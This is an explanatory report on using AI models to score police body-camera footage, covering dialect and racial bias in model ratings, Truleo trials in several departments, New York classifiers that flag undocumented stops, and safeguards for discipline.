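| Would you hire this person? | −31 points | +3 points |

All 19 models were also more likely to find anger in messages written in African American English, by 15 percentage points on average, though the difference was statistically significant in only nine of them.

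The result for anger is probably the most relevant to respect. Leaving out "is" doesn't make a complaint angrier, whereas professional tone depends partly on formality, and many people would call "gon'" less formal than "going to", whether or not they should.

Some of these gaps may be larger than a respect model would produce. Törnberg gave the models ten texts at a time, usually in a mix of dialects, and other research suggests that this makes the prejudice worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 for twelve traits, including politeness and rudeness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the African American English version as less polite and ruder, but most of the gaps were small to moderate. When they saw both versions together, the gaps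 usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap was about 52% larger on average. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase.

Having a model rate each stop separately, as in Los Angeles, is probably safer than asking it which of two stops was more respectful. A department that wants a ranking can still sort the stops by score.

### When the driver speaks the dialect

These experiments all measured how a model judges a speaker, so they apply fairly directly to an officer who speaks African American English. But in many stops the driver is the one who speaks the dialect, and it isn't obvious how that would change the officer's respect score.

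Bias in how the model interprets a driver's dialect might raise the officer's respect score. If the model takes the dialect as a sign of anger, it may see the officer's curtness as a reasonable response to a difficult person. It would then judge officers more leniently when they stopped Black drivers. The Los Angeles prompt encourages this reasoning by telling the model to consider "situational pressures or provocations".

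A driver's use of African American English could raise or lower the respect score a model gives the officer. The model was presumably trained on many accounts of police mistreating Black people, so it could learn to associate the dialect with disrespect and score officers lower for the same conduct. The published experiments don't show which effect is stronger, so no one can use them to decide whether a department's measured gap is too large or too small.

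### Stating a person's race

In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on a different police task, assigning one of five priority levels to an emergency call. For the race test, they wrote five calls, each in two versions. The caller said the suspect was a Black man in one version and didn't mention race in the other. Other calls tested religious appearance and gender.

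The models' answers barely changed when the right priority was obvious, such as for a stabbing in progress. The average change was 0.015 levels for violent events in progress and 0.207 for more ambiguous calls. If respect ratings work the same way, bias would affect the score of a mixed stop, like our brake-light stop, more than the score of a stop where the officer swears at the driver. That would be a problem because a review cutoff tends to matter most for mixed stops.

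Mentioning that the suspect was Black raised the priority of some calls and lowered that of others. It raised the priority by 0.12 levels in English for an aggressive drunk outside a bar, but lowered it by 0.22 for a man who had followed the caller home at night. The models may have been overcorrecting for a familiar stereotype. But Guey and colleagues didn't include a version with a white suspect, so some of the change may come from giving any description at all.

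Llama 4 Maverick looked the fairest of the 11 models when race was mentioned, which changed the priorities it assigned by only 0.007 levels on average. But it had some of the worst results in Törnberg's dialect experiment, where it rated the tone professional in 94% of answers about the Standard American English texts and in none of those about the African American English ones. A department that checked for bias only by stating people's race could easily pick this model and miss its dialect bias.

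### Bias from the neighbourhood

A model can also react to something that researchers didn't think to test. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, gave three models frames from 928 home-surveillance videos shared on an app for Amazon's Ring cameras, and asked each model whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators recorded the activity, apparent gender and skin tone of the person in each video, and the researchers looked up census data for the area.

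Darker skin did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police. But GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend it in neighbourhoods with more white residents, even though the models weren't told where the videos came from. With the activity and other factors held constant, an extra 10 percentage points of white residents was associated with a drop of about 3 points in GPT-4's chance of recommending a call, and 1.6 points in Gemini's. Claude's result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

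The evidence is somewhat mixed. In 81% of cases, GPT-4 refused to say whether to call the police, so its result comes from only 257 videos. When a video did show a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in majority-white neighbourhoods (65%) than in others (52%). Depending on the model and the situation, the bias could mean needless police calls in one place or too little help in another. These were early models, and current ones may behave differently.

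Still, the study suggests that checking a respect model only for bias related to the driver's race may miss other biases. Transcripts also contain hints about neighbourhood and class, such as street names, the make of the car, or a question about parole. Jain and colleagues point out that the usual test, which changes one trait at a time, works only if researchers know which trait to change and can change it without altering others. For example, researchers can't make a neighbourhood look whiter in a video without also changing the houses and cars.

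### Harm to drivers and to officers

For drivers, the main danger is that bias hides mistreatment. If a department uses scores to choose footage for review, reviewers may never see a stop with an inflated score. The driver probably won't know that the stop was scored, let alone that the score was wrong.

Some mistreatment is also easy to miss because the officer is polite. In interviews and focus groups in Los Angeles, people described questions that seemed to imply they didn't belong in the neighbourhood or were suspected of a crime. According to Graham and colleagues, nonwhite residents in particular mentioned such questions. An officer can politely ask "Do you live around here?" or "Are you on probation?" The Los Angeles annotators recorded these questions separately, but the respect rubric has no element for them. A model that learned to score greetings and explanations highly could therefore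 give a high score to a stop that the driver found humiliating.

Officers could get low scores for how they talk rather than how they treat people. Suppose an officer with a foreign accent deserves a 4.0. If half of the 1.36-point effect in Los Angeles came from prejudice, annotators would give him about 3.3, which is below the 3.5 cutoff in the earlier examples.

The Los Angeles rubric also counts officers' slang as unprofessional, along with sarcasm and mockery, but has no such rule for drivers. The rubric directly affects only the rationales, but it shows how easily a style of speech can be treated as a fault. Some Oakland officers said they used informal language to build rapport with Black drivers. If officers lose points for this, they may switch to formal speech with everyone, including drivers who find it cold.

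Bias against officers can also distort the measured gap between drivers. Suppose a department's Black officers make a larger share of the stops of Black drivers than of other drivers, and the model lowers their scores for using African American English. Stops of Black drivers would then get lower scores on average, even if every officer treated all drivers equally well. The department might report that its officers are less respectful to Black drivers, when the gap came from the model's bias against Black officers.

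### Holding the conduct fixed

The most direct way to look for this kind of bias is a counterfactual test. Researchers take a transcript, change who the people seem to be, keep everything the officer says and does the same, and see whether the score changes. In the brake-light stop, the driver might say "My son is waiting for me" in one version and "My son waitin' on me" in the other.

These invented scores, each an average over the possible ratings, show what a test might find for that stop:

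| Version | Officer's score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.9 |
| Driver's lines reworded in the same dialect | 3.9 |
| Driver's lines in African American English | 4.1 |
| Officer's lines in African American English | 3.6 |
| Driver has a typically Black name | 3.9 |
| Prompt states that the driver is Black | 3.9 |

Here the driver's dialect raises the officer's respect score and the officer's own dialect lowers it, while the name and the stated race have no effect. The second row is a control, and it shows that not every change in wording shifts the scores. Adding another dialect or ordinary typing errors would help show whether the effect is specific to African American English or occurs with any departure from standard spelling and grammar.

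It is hard to change the dialect of a transcript without also changing the officer's conduct. Dropping "is" from a sentence changes only the dialect, but replacing "ma'am" with "sis" also changes the officer's manners. Researchers should leave greetings, titles, reasons and orders unchanged, and ask people who speak the dialect whether the two versions sound natural and equally polite. They could also start from real stops in which the driver speaks African American English and translate those into Standard American English, so that at least one version is real speech.

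One stop isn't enough, because the effect will vary. There are two useful ways to summarise the results over many stops:

average effect = sum of (score in one dialect − score in the other) ÷ number of pairs

average size = sum of |score in one dialect − score in the other| ÷ number of pairs

If changing the dialect raises one officer's score by a point and lowers another's by a point, the average effect is 0, but the average size of the effect is 1. The department's overall gap would be about right, though both officers would have been scored unfairly. Kondapally and colleagues use the average size, which they call the counterfactual fairness gap, alongside a version of the average effect. The average size can't be negative, so even a fair model will have a positive value if its ratings vary at random. Researchers should compare it with the change they get from rating the same version twice.

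If the effect of dialect typically varies by 0.5 points from stop to stop, the margin of error for the average effect would be about 0.1 with 100 pairs and about 0.05 with 400. Rating these pairs costs little compared with human annotation because the model does all the rating.

We can also put the result back into the equation for the measured gap. Suppose a driver's use of African American English raises the officer's score by 0.2 points on average, and 40% of the department's Black drivers and 2% of its white drivers speak it. Scores for Black drivers' stops would then be too high by 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.02), or about 0.08 points, relative to those for white drivers' stops. The measured gap would be too small by the same amount, which could hide a modest real difference.

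A transcript test can't detect transcription errors or prejudice that depends on hearing an accent. Researchers could test for both by having actors perform the same stop in different accents and dialects, keeping their tone as similar as possible. They could run the recordings through the whole process to see how the transcripts and scores change. They could also ask annotators to rate the recordings, with each annotator seeing only one version. Because the officer's conduct would be nearly the same in every version, a difference in the annotators' ratings would be good evidence of prejudice, which the Los Angeles regression can't provide.

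There doesn't seem to be a published counterfactual test of officer-respect scores. The dispatch study is the closest in policing, but it concerns the urgency of a call. Golazizian and colleagues included the officer's or driver's apparent traits in one of their trial prompts, but they don't report swapping those traits. They report the model's errors by annotator group but not by driver or officer group. Adding the driver and officer breakdowns would be an easy first step, though a test set of about 136 ratings probably contains hardly any accented officers.

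If a test finds bias, researchers can use the same pairs to train the model to ignore dialect. Kondapally and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, training it to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the Standard American English one. When the model rated tweets separately, the average gap shrank for about half the traits and grew for others. The results for side-by-side ratings were also mixed. Telling the models to be fair sometimes worked better but was less reliable, because the results depended on the wording of the prompt. Anyone who tries to remove bias from a respect model should therefore repeat the test afterwards on new stops, checking separately for bias when the officer speaks the dialect and when the driver does.

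## What happens when departments score officers

Police departments have begun scoring their officers without waiting for bias tests. The best-documented commercial product is Truleo, which a Chicago company of the same name began selling in 2021. Truleo searches a transcript for things an officer should or shouldn't say and grades the encounter for "professionalism", which only partly overlaps with respect. The Los Angeles model, by contrast, is designed to predict how a person would rate the officer.

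### How Truleo grades an encounter

Like other commercial tools, Truleo transcribes the camera's audio and searches the text for keywords and patterns, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). It doesn't analyse the video. Supervisors choose which words or events trigger an email to them, and are supposed to watch the footage the system flags.

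Truleo also grades officers. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer who led its largest trials, explained the grading to Asher in *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams*. A lot of explanatory language counts as highly professional, while threats, profanity and insults earn a low grade. Most other encounters count as standard. One rule, according to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), gives officers points for professionalism when they use more than 25 words to explain something.

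In the brake-light stop, the officer could say in six words, "Your left brake light is out." To earn the points, the officer could take 31 words and say, "I'm stopping you today because your left brake light is out, and the vehicle code requires every car to have working lamps so that drivers behind can see you slowing down." A driver who is late to pick up her son might well prefer the short version.

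Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* reports that Truleo automatically emails officers after a highly professional encounter, or when they stay composed with an angry person. Truleo also produces figures on members of the public, which Arnold Ventures' *A process and outcome evaluation of automated body worn camera review technology* lists as gratitude, risk and noncompliance.

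Automated scoring appeals to departments because supervisors can watch only a small share of the footage. Adams points out that a busy sergeant who must review five videos a week will probably pick short, easy ones. In Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, which has 14 officers, required spot checks covered only about 1% of the stored footage. The chief there now gets an email every evening listing incidents to check. He reported finding no misconduct, which could mean there was none or that the software missed it.

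By September 2024, about 30 agencies used Truleo. Alameda, California, paid $36,000 a year, and larger departments paid more. New York's police signed up for a trial covering 1,000 of their roughly 36,000 officers. Truleo's co-founder told MIT Technology Review that the company has "no idea what happens downstream", so it doesn't know how often departments act on its findings.

### Praise in Alameda, cancellation in Seattle

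Alameda's police chief, Nishant Joshi, uses Truleo largely to praise officers. It can pick out encounters in which an officer stays professional while someone swears at them, which supervisors would otherwise rarely notice. Joshi then sends the officer a clip with a compliment.

The company also reports that uses of force in Alameda fell by 36%, but that figure comes from its own study, and in a small city a change this large could be due to chance. If incidents had fallen from 25 to 16, for example, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about one time in five.

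Vallejo, California, announced its adoption of Truleo at the same time as Alameda, and its chief told Police1 that he wanted to increase "respectfulness and professionalism". Vallejo officers and their union blamed the software for inaccuracies and labour violations, and the union's president believed its purpose was to discipline officers. An interim chief later cancelled the contract. Open Vallejo's *Seattle police ended body camera analysis* (2023) reports that the cancellation came after the software had allegedly begun to reveal unprofessional behaviour.

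Seattle hired Truleo in 2021. In January 2023, an officer driving 74 mph in a 25 mph zone killed Jaahnavi Kandula, a 23-year-old student. Another officer, the vice president of the police union, examined the driver for signs of impairment. Afterwards, his own camera recorded him on the phone with the union's president, laughing about Kandula's death and saying she had "limited value". He later said he had been mocking how lawyers argue about such cases.

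Less than two weeks after that call, the union's president learned that the department was using Truleo. He complained to the chief that officers felt "spied on", and he says the department ended the contract the same day. The department had been about to keep the software for two more years, at a cost of $400,000, according to Carter in *Decision to halt program analyzing Seattle police bodycam video under scrutiny*.

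The department said it made its decision because of reactions to news coverage, which had included privacy concerns from the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington. But Axios' *Seattle police union accuses department of "spying" on officers* (2023) suggests that the union's objections may have mattered more. The chief also later cited officers' fear of being spied on when FOX 13 Seattle covered the controversy in *'There's not much I can say, but I can listen'*.

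The officer said he hadn't known that his camera was on, which is a reason to doubt that the union wanted to bury the recording. It is unclear whether Truleo flagged the remark. MIT Technology Review reports that it did, while the department says an employee came across the video during routine work. Open Vallejo reports only that Truleo might have flagged it, because the software labelled recordings as a "risk" if they contained certain words, such as "dead". That keyword would also flag many recordings of officers doing their jobs properly at fatal crashes.

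The union's president later told NPR that he didn't oppose Truleo itself, but that the department should negotiate its use in the union contract. He said nobody had told officers about the software, and the lack of notice seems to have done more damage than anything the software found.

### Trials in Aurora and Richland County

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports two randomised trials of AI review in large agencies. The researchers preregistered both trials, recording their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to pick flattering results.

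One trial took place in Aurora, Colorado, whose police were under a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement to reform. The other was in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina, which had no outside oversight. The researchers randomly assigned officers to one of three groups:

- no feedback from Truleo;
- feedback sent directly to the officer;
- feedback sent to a supervisor, who passed it on.

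Adams and colleagues describe the findings as "mixed but positive". They report that each agency improved on only one of the two measures. Substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora, and highly professional encounters rose in Richland County.

The reported percentage changes in officers' behaviour are large, but they mean little without the starting levels. The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras* reports that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 Aurora officers over six months. Truleo's *Study*, a press release, reports an 82% rise in professional behaviour among 180 Richland deputies. An 82% rise could take highly professional encounters from 20% to 36% of the total, or from 1% to 1.8%.

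Adams and colleagues think the effects depended on the setting. Adams says AI review can improve the worst conduct in an agency going through major reform and the best conduct in a stable one. This is plausible, since a department where officers swear more has more swearing to eliminate. But the two agencies differ in many ways besides the consent decree, and two trials can't show which difference mattered.

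Adams also told Asher that direct feedback did more to increase highly professional conduct, while feedback through supervisors did more to reduce unprofessional conduct. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had around 73 officers in Aurora and 60 in Richland County, so this comparison is less certain than the overall results. The difference makes sense, though, because an officer who swears at people has more reason to stop when a supervisor is reading the transcripts.

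Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract end months before these results came out. The chief who brought in Truleo had worked for the company. He told CBS News (*Aurora Police Department getting new AI system to review bodycam footage*) that the discussions had begun before he arrived and that he had given up his financial interest.

### The Arizona trial

Michael White and Aili Malm led a separate trial in the police departments of Apache Junction and Casa Grande, Arizona, which had just under 100 officers in total. Officers were randomly assigned to work with or without Truleo for six months, and the researchers compared the two groups' professionalism grades, uses of force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports the results.

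Officers with Truleo were more likely to earn a "High Professionalism" rating in both departments, but the differences were not statistically significant. With about 50 officers in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It neither confirms nor contradicts the Richland result.

Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that combined the departments. The combined results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons, which account for the higher chance of a false positive when many outcomes are tested. Six outcomes in two departments make 12 comparisons. If Truleo had no effect on any of them and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹²).

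The fall in force is still worth following up, because this kind of benefit matters most and doesn't depend on Truleo's grades. A larger trial could determine whether the effect is real. The Arizona project also planned to include the state's Department of Public Safety, a much bigger agency.

Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the Arizona research, discloses that it has also given money to Truleo and to local governments that want to use it.

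### Better treatment or better wording

In the Arizona trial, Truleo itself produced the professionalism ratings. The outcomes in Aurora and Richland County also seem to be Truleo's own categories. This is a problem because the officers in the feedback groups could see how the software graded them and learn its rules, while the other officers could not:

measured effect = real effect on conduct + (average error with feedback − average error without feedback)

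Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but it doesn't stop the software from becoming less accurate for one group once its members know what earns points.

Suppose Truleo rates 20% of encounters as highly professional when officers get no feedback and 36% when they do. People who watch the same footage, without knowing which officers got feedback, also rate 20% of the first group's encounters as highly professional, but only 24% of the second group's. By their standard, only 4 points of the 16-point difference would be a real improvement, and the other 12 would come from officers learning how Truleo scores them.

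A few officers told Adams's team that they were deliberately following Truleo's rules, and White found that Arizona officers were "acutely aware" of what to say to get the "attaboy" email.

Adams asks whether it matters if an officer's behavior improves without a change of heart. For the driver, it often doesn't. A driver who hears why an officer pulled them over is better off than one left guessing, even if the officer only wanted a higher score. An officer who stops insulting people treats them better, whatever the motive. White makes a similar argument, based on research suggesting that officers who explain and listen more may face less escalation.

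But that benefit depends on the score rewarding things that help drivers. The officer in our stop could recite his 31 words while the driver was trying to explain about her son, and still get his points. Rho and colleagues found that stops were less likely to escalate when officers gave a reason, but that finding is of limited help here because those officers weren't giving reasons to satisfy software.

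The fall in bad language in Aurora is more convincing than the rise in explanations in Richland County, because it's harder to stop threatening and insulting people without treating them better. Still, our officer's "Ma'am, the documents" contains no forbidden word, and officers could also appear to improve by recording less. Researchers could check whether they record less by comparing how many recordings each group makes per dispatched call.

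These trials would benefit most from an outcome measure that Truleo didn't produce. In Virginia Beach, for example, human coders had already watched the footage before TrustStat scored it. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil-liberties evaluation of Truleo, calls for independent testing of the claimed benefits. Researchers could also ask the people officers stopped how they were treated. Complaints are the only outcome listed for Arizona that comes from the public, and most people who feel disrespected never file one.

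Another easy test is possible in Aurora. Its officers lost the feedback when the contract ended, but presumably kept recording. If blinded raters found that the officers' language stayed better afterwards, that would suggest they had formed a lasting habit and weren't just speaking better because the software was scoring them.

### Screening for unlawful stops in New York

The New York study that Denerstein filed in April 2026 looks for legal problems rather than rudeness. To detain someone, an officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime and must file a report. If an officer instead records the encounter as low-level, as if the person were free to leave, anyone who checks the paperwork won't see that a stop took place.

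The researchers trained classifiers on encounters that retired judges or the monitor's experts had already reviewed:

| What the classifier separates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correctly documented stops from correctly documented low-level encounters | 91.0% |
| Undocumented stops from genuine low-level encounters | 72.9% |
| All stops from all low-level encounters | 81.7% |
| Lawful stops from stops with a constitutional violation | 71.6% |

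The researchers balanced the tasks by discarding cases at random until there were equal numbers of each kind, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They tested each classifier only on encounters it hadn't trained on.

The classifiers in the table learn a weight for each of up to 5,000 common words and short phrases, much as the Oakland model did with its politeness features. They aren't LLMs, but they did slightly better than two small language models, DistilBERT and ModernBERT. This shows that a simple, inspectable method can be competitive on a narrow question, though not how a much larger current model would do.

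The weights show what the classifiers rely on. Officers who documented a stop properly were more likely to mention "the reason" for it and to say whether the person was "free to go". Undocumented stops had more indirect phrases, such as "you don't mind", and more pushback from civilians, such as "nothing on me".

The phrases associated with unlawful stops included "why you running" and "for no reason", but also "explain to you" and offers of a business card, which sound like signs of a well-run stop. Perhaps officers explain themselves more when someone objects to being detained. Whatever the cause, an officer could earn Truleo's points for a long explanation during a stop that was illegal from the start.

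Politeness can even create a legal problem when officers ask for consent to search. The researchers also studied 1,770 stops in which officers had documented such a request. The word "search" appeared in only 46% of them and "consent" in 12.7%. Officers often asked to "check" instead, or began with "do you mind". These phrases soften a request, and the Oakland model would probably have credited some of them. People refused such requests both with "No, I don't want you to take a look" and with "Yeah, I mind", so a bare yes or no can be impossible to interpret. An officer could earn a higher respect score for phrasing that leaves it unclear whether the person agreed.

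### Finding the hidden stops faster

The screening result mentioned earlier comes from 1,156 encounters that officers had labelled as low-level. The monitor's experts had found undocumented stops in 216 of them, or 18.7%. When the researchers ranked the encounters by the classifier's estimated probability of a stop, the top 300 contained about 109 of the 216, whereas about 56 would be expected in a random 300.

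The classifier roughly halves the work of finding half of the stops, which is a substantial saving. To find as many by random review, the monitor would have to watch about 578 encounters. The filing describes the result as finding half of the stops with a quarter of the effort, but that compares the classifier with the full audit, which found all of them.

The filing's projection for the whole city is much less reliable. The classifier's seven highest-ranked encounters were all undocumented stops, so the researchers estimate that auditing the top 3% of recordings might be right almost every time. With 183,000 low-level recordings a month in 2025, that would be 5,490 undocumented stops a month. But seven is 3% of the 216 undocumented stops and only 0.6% of the 1,156 encounters. With 0.6%, the same projection gives about 1,100 recordings a month, and seven correct answers in a row would not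 be very surprising even if the true hit rate were 65%.

### Racial gaps in the estimates

The researchers also used the classifiers to compare how "stop-like" low-level encounters sounded for different groups. The table shows how many percentage points higher the estimated probability of a stop was than in encounters with white people and people of other races, after adjusting for gender, borough, local crime and, in the first row, several other factors:

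| Data the classifier learned from | Hispanic people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly documented encounters | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Encounters audited by the monitor | 5.5 | 8.9 |
| Both | 9.0 | 10.3 |

Without the adjustments, the largest gap was 11.2 points. With them, if the classifier gave encounters with white people an average probability of 20%, it would give comparable encounters with Black people about 27% to 30%.

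This could mean that officers treat Black and Hispanic people more as if they were under detention. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, point to officers' greater use of commands, casual language and profanity with these groups. Another possible cause is that the classifier learned to treat words common among Black New Yorkers as signs of a stop, because about 57% of the interactions with Black people in the data were stops, compared with 30% for white people and people of other races.

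To check this, the researchers trained a classifier only on interactions with Black people, so that it couldn't use differences between racial groups as a shortcut. The gaps shrank to 6.8 points for Black people and 6.9 for Hispanic people but remained highly significant. This test is better than anything published for the respect models, and it makes it unlikely that the shortcut explains the whole gap.

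Officers' behaviour may not explain the rest. The classifiers used everyone's words because the speaker labels were so bad. If Black people protest more often when an officer questions them, perhaps because they have been questioned before, their encounters would sound more like stops even if officers said the same things to everyone. Transcription errors could also differ by race.

These gaps affect whose encounters get reviewed. Some encounters with white people that experts judged to be stops sounded like low-level encounters, so a reviewer who started at the top of the ranking would tend to miss them. If part of the gap comes from dialect, flags on encounters with Black people would also be wrong more often. The monitor could check for both problems by recording how many flags reviewers confirm for each group, and how many hidden stops they find in a random sample of encounters the classifier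 didn't flag.

### How often a flag is right

The 72.9% accuracy comes from a balanced test, in which half of the low-level encounters were hidden stops. At that rate, roughly three in four flags would be correct. A smaller share would be correct if hidden stops were rarer, and the earlier review by retired judges found them in 3% of low-level encounters.

Suppose the classifier is right 72.9% of the time on both kinds of encounter, and it screens 1,000 encounters of which 30 hide a stop. It flags about 22 of the 30. It also wrongly flags 27.1% of the other 970, which is about 263. So only 22 of the 285 flags are correct, or about 8%:

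share of flags that are correct = (b × a) ÷ [b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − a)]

Here *a* is the accuracy and *b* is the share of encounters that hide a stop. The result depends heavily on *b*:

| Encounters that hide a stop | Correct flags per 1,000 encounters | False flags per 1,000 encounters | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 365 | 136 | 73% |
| 18.7% | 136 | 220 | 38% |
| 3% | 22 | 263 | 8% |

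The middle row uses the share from the monitor's audits, which covered only encounters at the more serious of the two low levels. Officers can ask accusatory questions at that level, so it isn't surprising that more of these encounters turned into detentions.

A department can improve on 8% by reviewing only the highest-ranked encounters. In the monitor's sample, this could find about 30% of the hidden stops with a hit rate near 50%. But the hit rate also depends on how common hidden stops are. If only 3% of encounters contained a hidden stop, it would fall to about 12% with the same rates of detection and false alarm. Nobody has tested this at full scale, but the researchers may be right to expect better results there, because a reviewer with hundreds of thousands of recordings can choose only the most extreme ones.

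### Why a flag can't support a finding

Even 8% is useful for a review queue, because a reviewer would watch about 13 flagged encounters to find one hidden stop, compared with about 33 chosen at random. Reviewing the 12 false alarms takes some time, and the officers involved may never know that anyone looked.

If the department treated each flag as a finding, 92 of every 100 officers it accused would have done nothing wrong. A higher cutoff would reduce that number, but a flag would still only reflect how often similar-sounding encounters turned out to be stops, not what this officer did. The flag may not even be based on the officer's words, since a civilian saying "nothing on me" can raise the probability. The classifier also can't detect whether officers were blocking the person's way, which may decide the legal question.

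At 72.9% accuracy, an officer with 100 genuine low-level encounters would get about 27 flags, and one who hid 10 stops among 100 encounters would get about 32. Each total could easily vary by four or five through chance, so a supervisor couldn't reliably tell the two officers apart from their flag counts. The filing suggests using language patterns as early warning signs of problem officers, which would need much more accurate classifiers or a great many encounters per officer.

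A screening tool also won't help much if the people who review the footage it selects approve nearly everything. In the third quarter of 2024, New York's field supervisors judged 3% of the stops they reviewed to be unlawful, while the monitor's team judged 11% of its sample to be improper. In a 2022 review, supervisors had approved every stop by the department's Neighborhood Safety Teams, but the monitor found only 63% of them lawful.

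Finding a violation doesn't guarantee a consequence either. In 2024, the department's own quality assurance staff identified more than 4,000 improper stops, frisks and searches. Eight of them led to a formal penalty from a supervisor, and another 110 led to a negative comment on the officer's record.

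## Safeguards when scores inform discipline or policy

Once scores affect an officer's career or a department's policy, several different things can go wrong, and no single safeguard covers them all.

| What can go wrong | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| A department punishes an officer because of a weak score | Limits on use |
| The tool worked elsewhere but fails on local footage | Validation against local human coders |
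| Errors fall mostly on one group | Tests by race, dialect and accent |
| A software update shifts the scores | Fixed model versions |
| Reviewers defer to the score | Human review before anyone sees the score |
| The software misses bad stops | Random review of unflagged footage |
| An officer can't answer a wrong score | Notice and a right to contest |
| The police and the vendor make all the rules | Public approval and independent testing |
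| Scoring exposes the people on the recordings | Privacy rules |

### Limits on use

A written limit on how a department may use scores is the cheapest safeguard because it needs no new software or staff. It fails if supervisors can still see the scores and quietly consider them when deciding promotions.

The researchers who build these tools also acknowledge limits. Golazizian and colleagues limit their claims about deploying their model and caution that a rubric written for traffic stops may not suit other encounters. The New York researchers say that stop-like language doesn't by itself prove that officers detained anyone or meant to discriminate. In the study Denerstein filed, they also warn organisations against pursuing a convenient measure instead of the outcome they want.

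In its 2025 study, the R Street Institute proposes that people make all final decisions about discipline. It would also bar departments from searching old footage for minor infractions without a formal complaint or a specific investigative need. The second rule is hard to reconcile with software that scores every recording, because scoring all the footage amounts to searching it. One workable version would let a department use scores for coaching, praise and citywide averages, but open a case against an officer only if a reviewer sees serious misconduct. The department would have to define "serious" in advance, because a supervisor might be tempted to call an unlawful frisk minor if it was quick and polite.

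### The case for and against discipline

The argument for using scores in discipline is that the present system catches so little. Denerstein (2026), in *Thirty-Second Report*, compares four sets of reviews of New York stops from the last quarter of 2025. These are the shares that each group of reviewers judged unlawful:

| Reviewers | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court monitor's team | 9% | 24% | 25% |
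| Department's central auditors | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Local commands | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| First-line supervisors | 2% | 8% | 8% |

The gap was even wider in the first half of 2025, when the monitor's team judged 11% of stops unlawful and supervisors reviewing the same stops judged 1% unlawful. By the team's standard, supervisors missed at least ten of every eleven unlawful stops.

Even the violations that the department finds rarely bring discipline. Denerstein (2026), in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update*, reports what local commands did about 305 stops that the department's own auditors had found unlawful in those six months:

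| Response | Stops |
|---|---|
| Instructed the officer | 150 |
| Took no action | 97 |
| Rejected the auditors' finding | 29 |
| Put a negative comment on the officer's record | 21 |
| Imposed formal discipline | 8 |

In the year to September 2024, none of the 1,083 stops that auditors found unlawful led to formal discipline, according to the *Twenty-Sixth Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2025). In one Bronx precinct, one officer received instruction or training 14 times that year, and one sergeant received 21 notices for failing to spot unlawful actions.

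These figures are a good argument for finding more violations but a weaker one for disciplining officers based on scores. The auditors found those 305 stops without AI, and the command did nothing in nearly a third of the cases, so better flags would mostly add to the cases that commands ignore.

Pressure from senior officials on commanders may do more. Officials questioned the commanders of southern Brooklyn about their officers' stops three times in about three months. By the third meeting, some commands had begun to discipline or reassign officers with repeated failures, and only 1% of the encounters that officials checked lacked required paperwork. However, there was no comparison group, and the improvement may not have lasted. Officials called the borough's commanders back in January 2026 because they had again stopped disciplining officers with repeated failures.

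The argument against using scores is that they are too inaccurate. A model that predicts officer ratings only slightly better than a constant guess can't establish what one officer did, and when violations are rare, most flags are false alarms. Lax supervision is a reason to send more footage to reviewers who don't work for the officer's commander, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate.

Discipline should therefore be based on what a reviewer saw and on a rule that already existed. In California, for example, a supervisor could ask whether the officer in the brake-light stop broke the rule that officers must give the reason for a stop before questioning the driver. The officer might reply that asking for a license isn't questioning. They could settle that by reading the law and watching the recording, and the model's score of 3 wouldn't help.

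### Checking the tool on local footage

Before relying on a tool, a department should have people rate a random sample of its own stops without seeing the tool's scores, then compare the ratings with the scores stop by stop. The department or an outside evaluator should draw the sample, since a vendor could choose recordings that are easy to score.

Paying people to rate 200 stops would cost much less than the software. If two raters each spent half an hour on each stop, their wages would come to $6,000 at $30 an hour, the top rate Golazizian and colleagues paid annotators. ProPublica puts the price of Truleo at around $50,000 a year. Training the raters and managing the project would add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

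Validation can still mislead if the raters all have similar backgrounds, or if the department tests the tool on traffic stops and then uses it on domestic disputes. The department should also compare the tool with a simple rule that needs no AI, such as reviewing the stops that officers started on their own initiative, rather than after an emergency call or a witness's report. If the tool selects footage no better than that rule, it isn't worth buying for that purpose. In the New York audit for late 2025, these self-initiated stops made up 156 of the 405 stops sampled (39%) but about two-thirds of the unlawful ones. The monitor's team had added extra stops by special units and in public housing, so the citywide shares may differ.

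For respect, the equivalent rule might be to review stops with a search, which Los Angeles annotators rated lower.

### Testing for unequal errors

An overall test can miss errors that affect one group, so the department also needs to compare human and model ratings for each racial group of drivers. If the model is typically off by 0.7 points, it takes about 380 human-rated stops per group to measure the difference in average error between two groups to within 0.1 points. With one rater per stop, wages would be roughly $11,400 on the same assumptions.

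Most departments will have too few stops by officers with a particular accent to do this, so the counterfactual tests and staged recordings described earlier are more practical for them.

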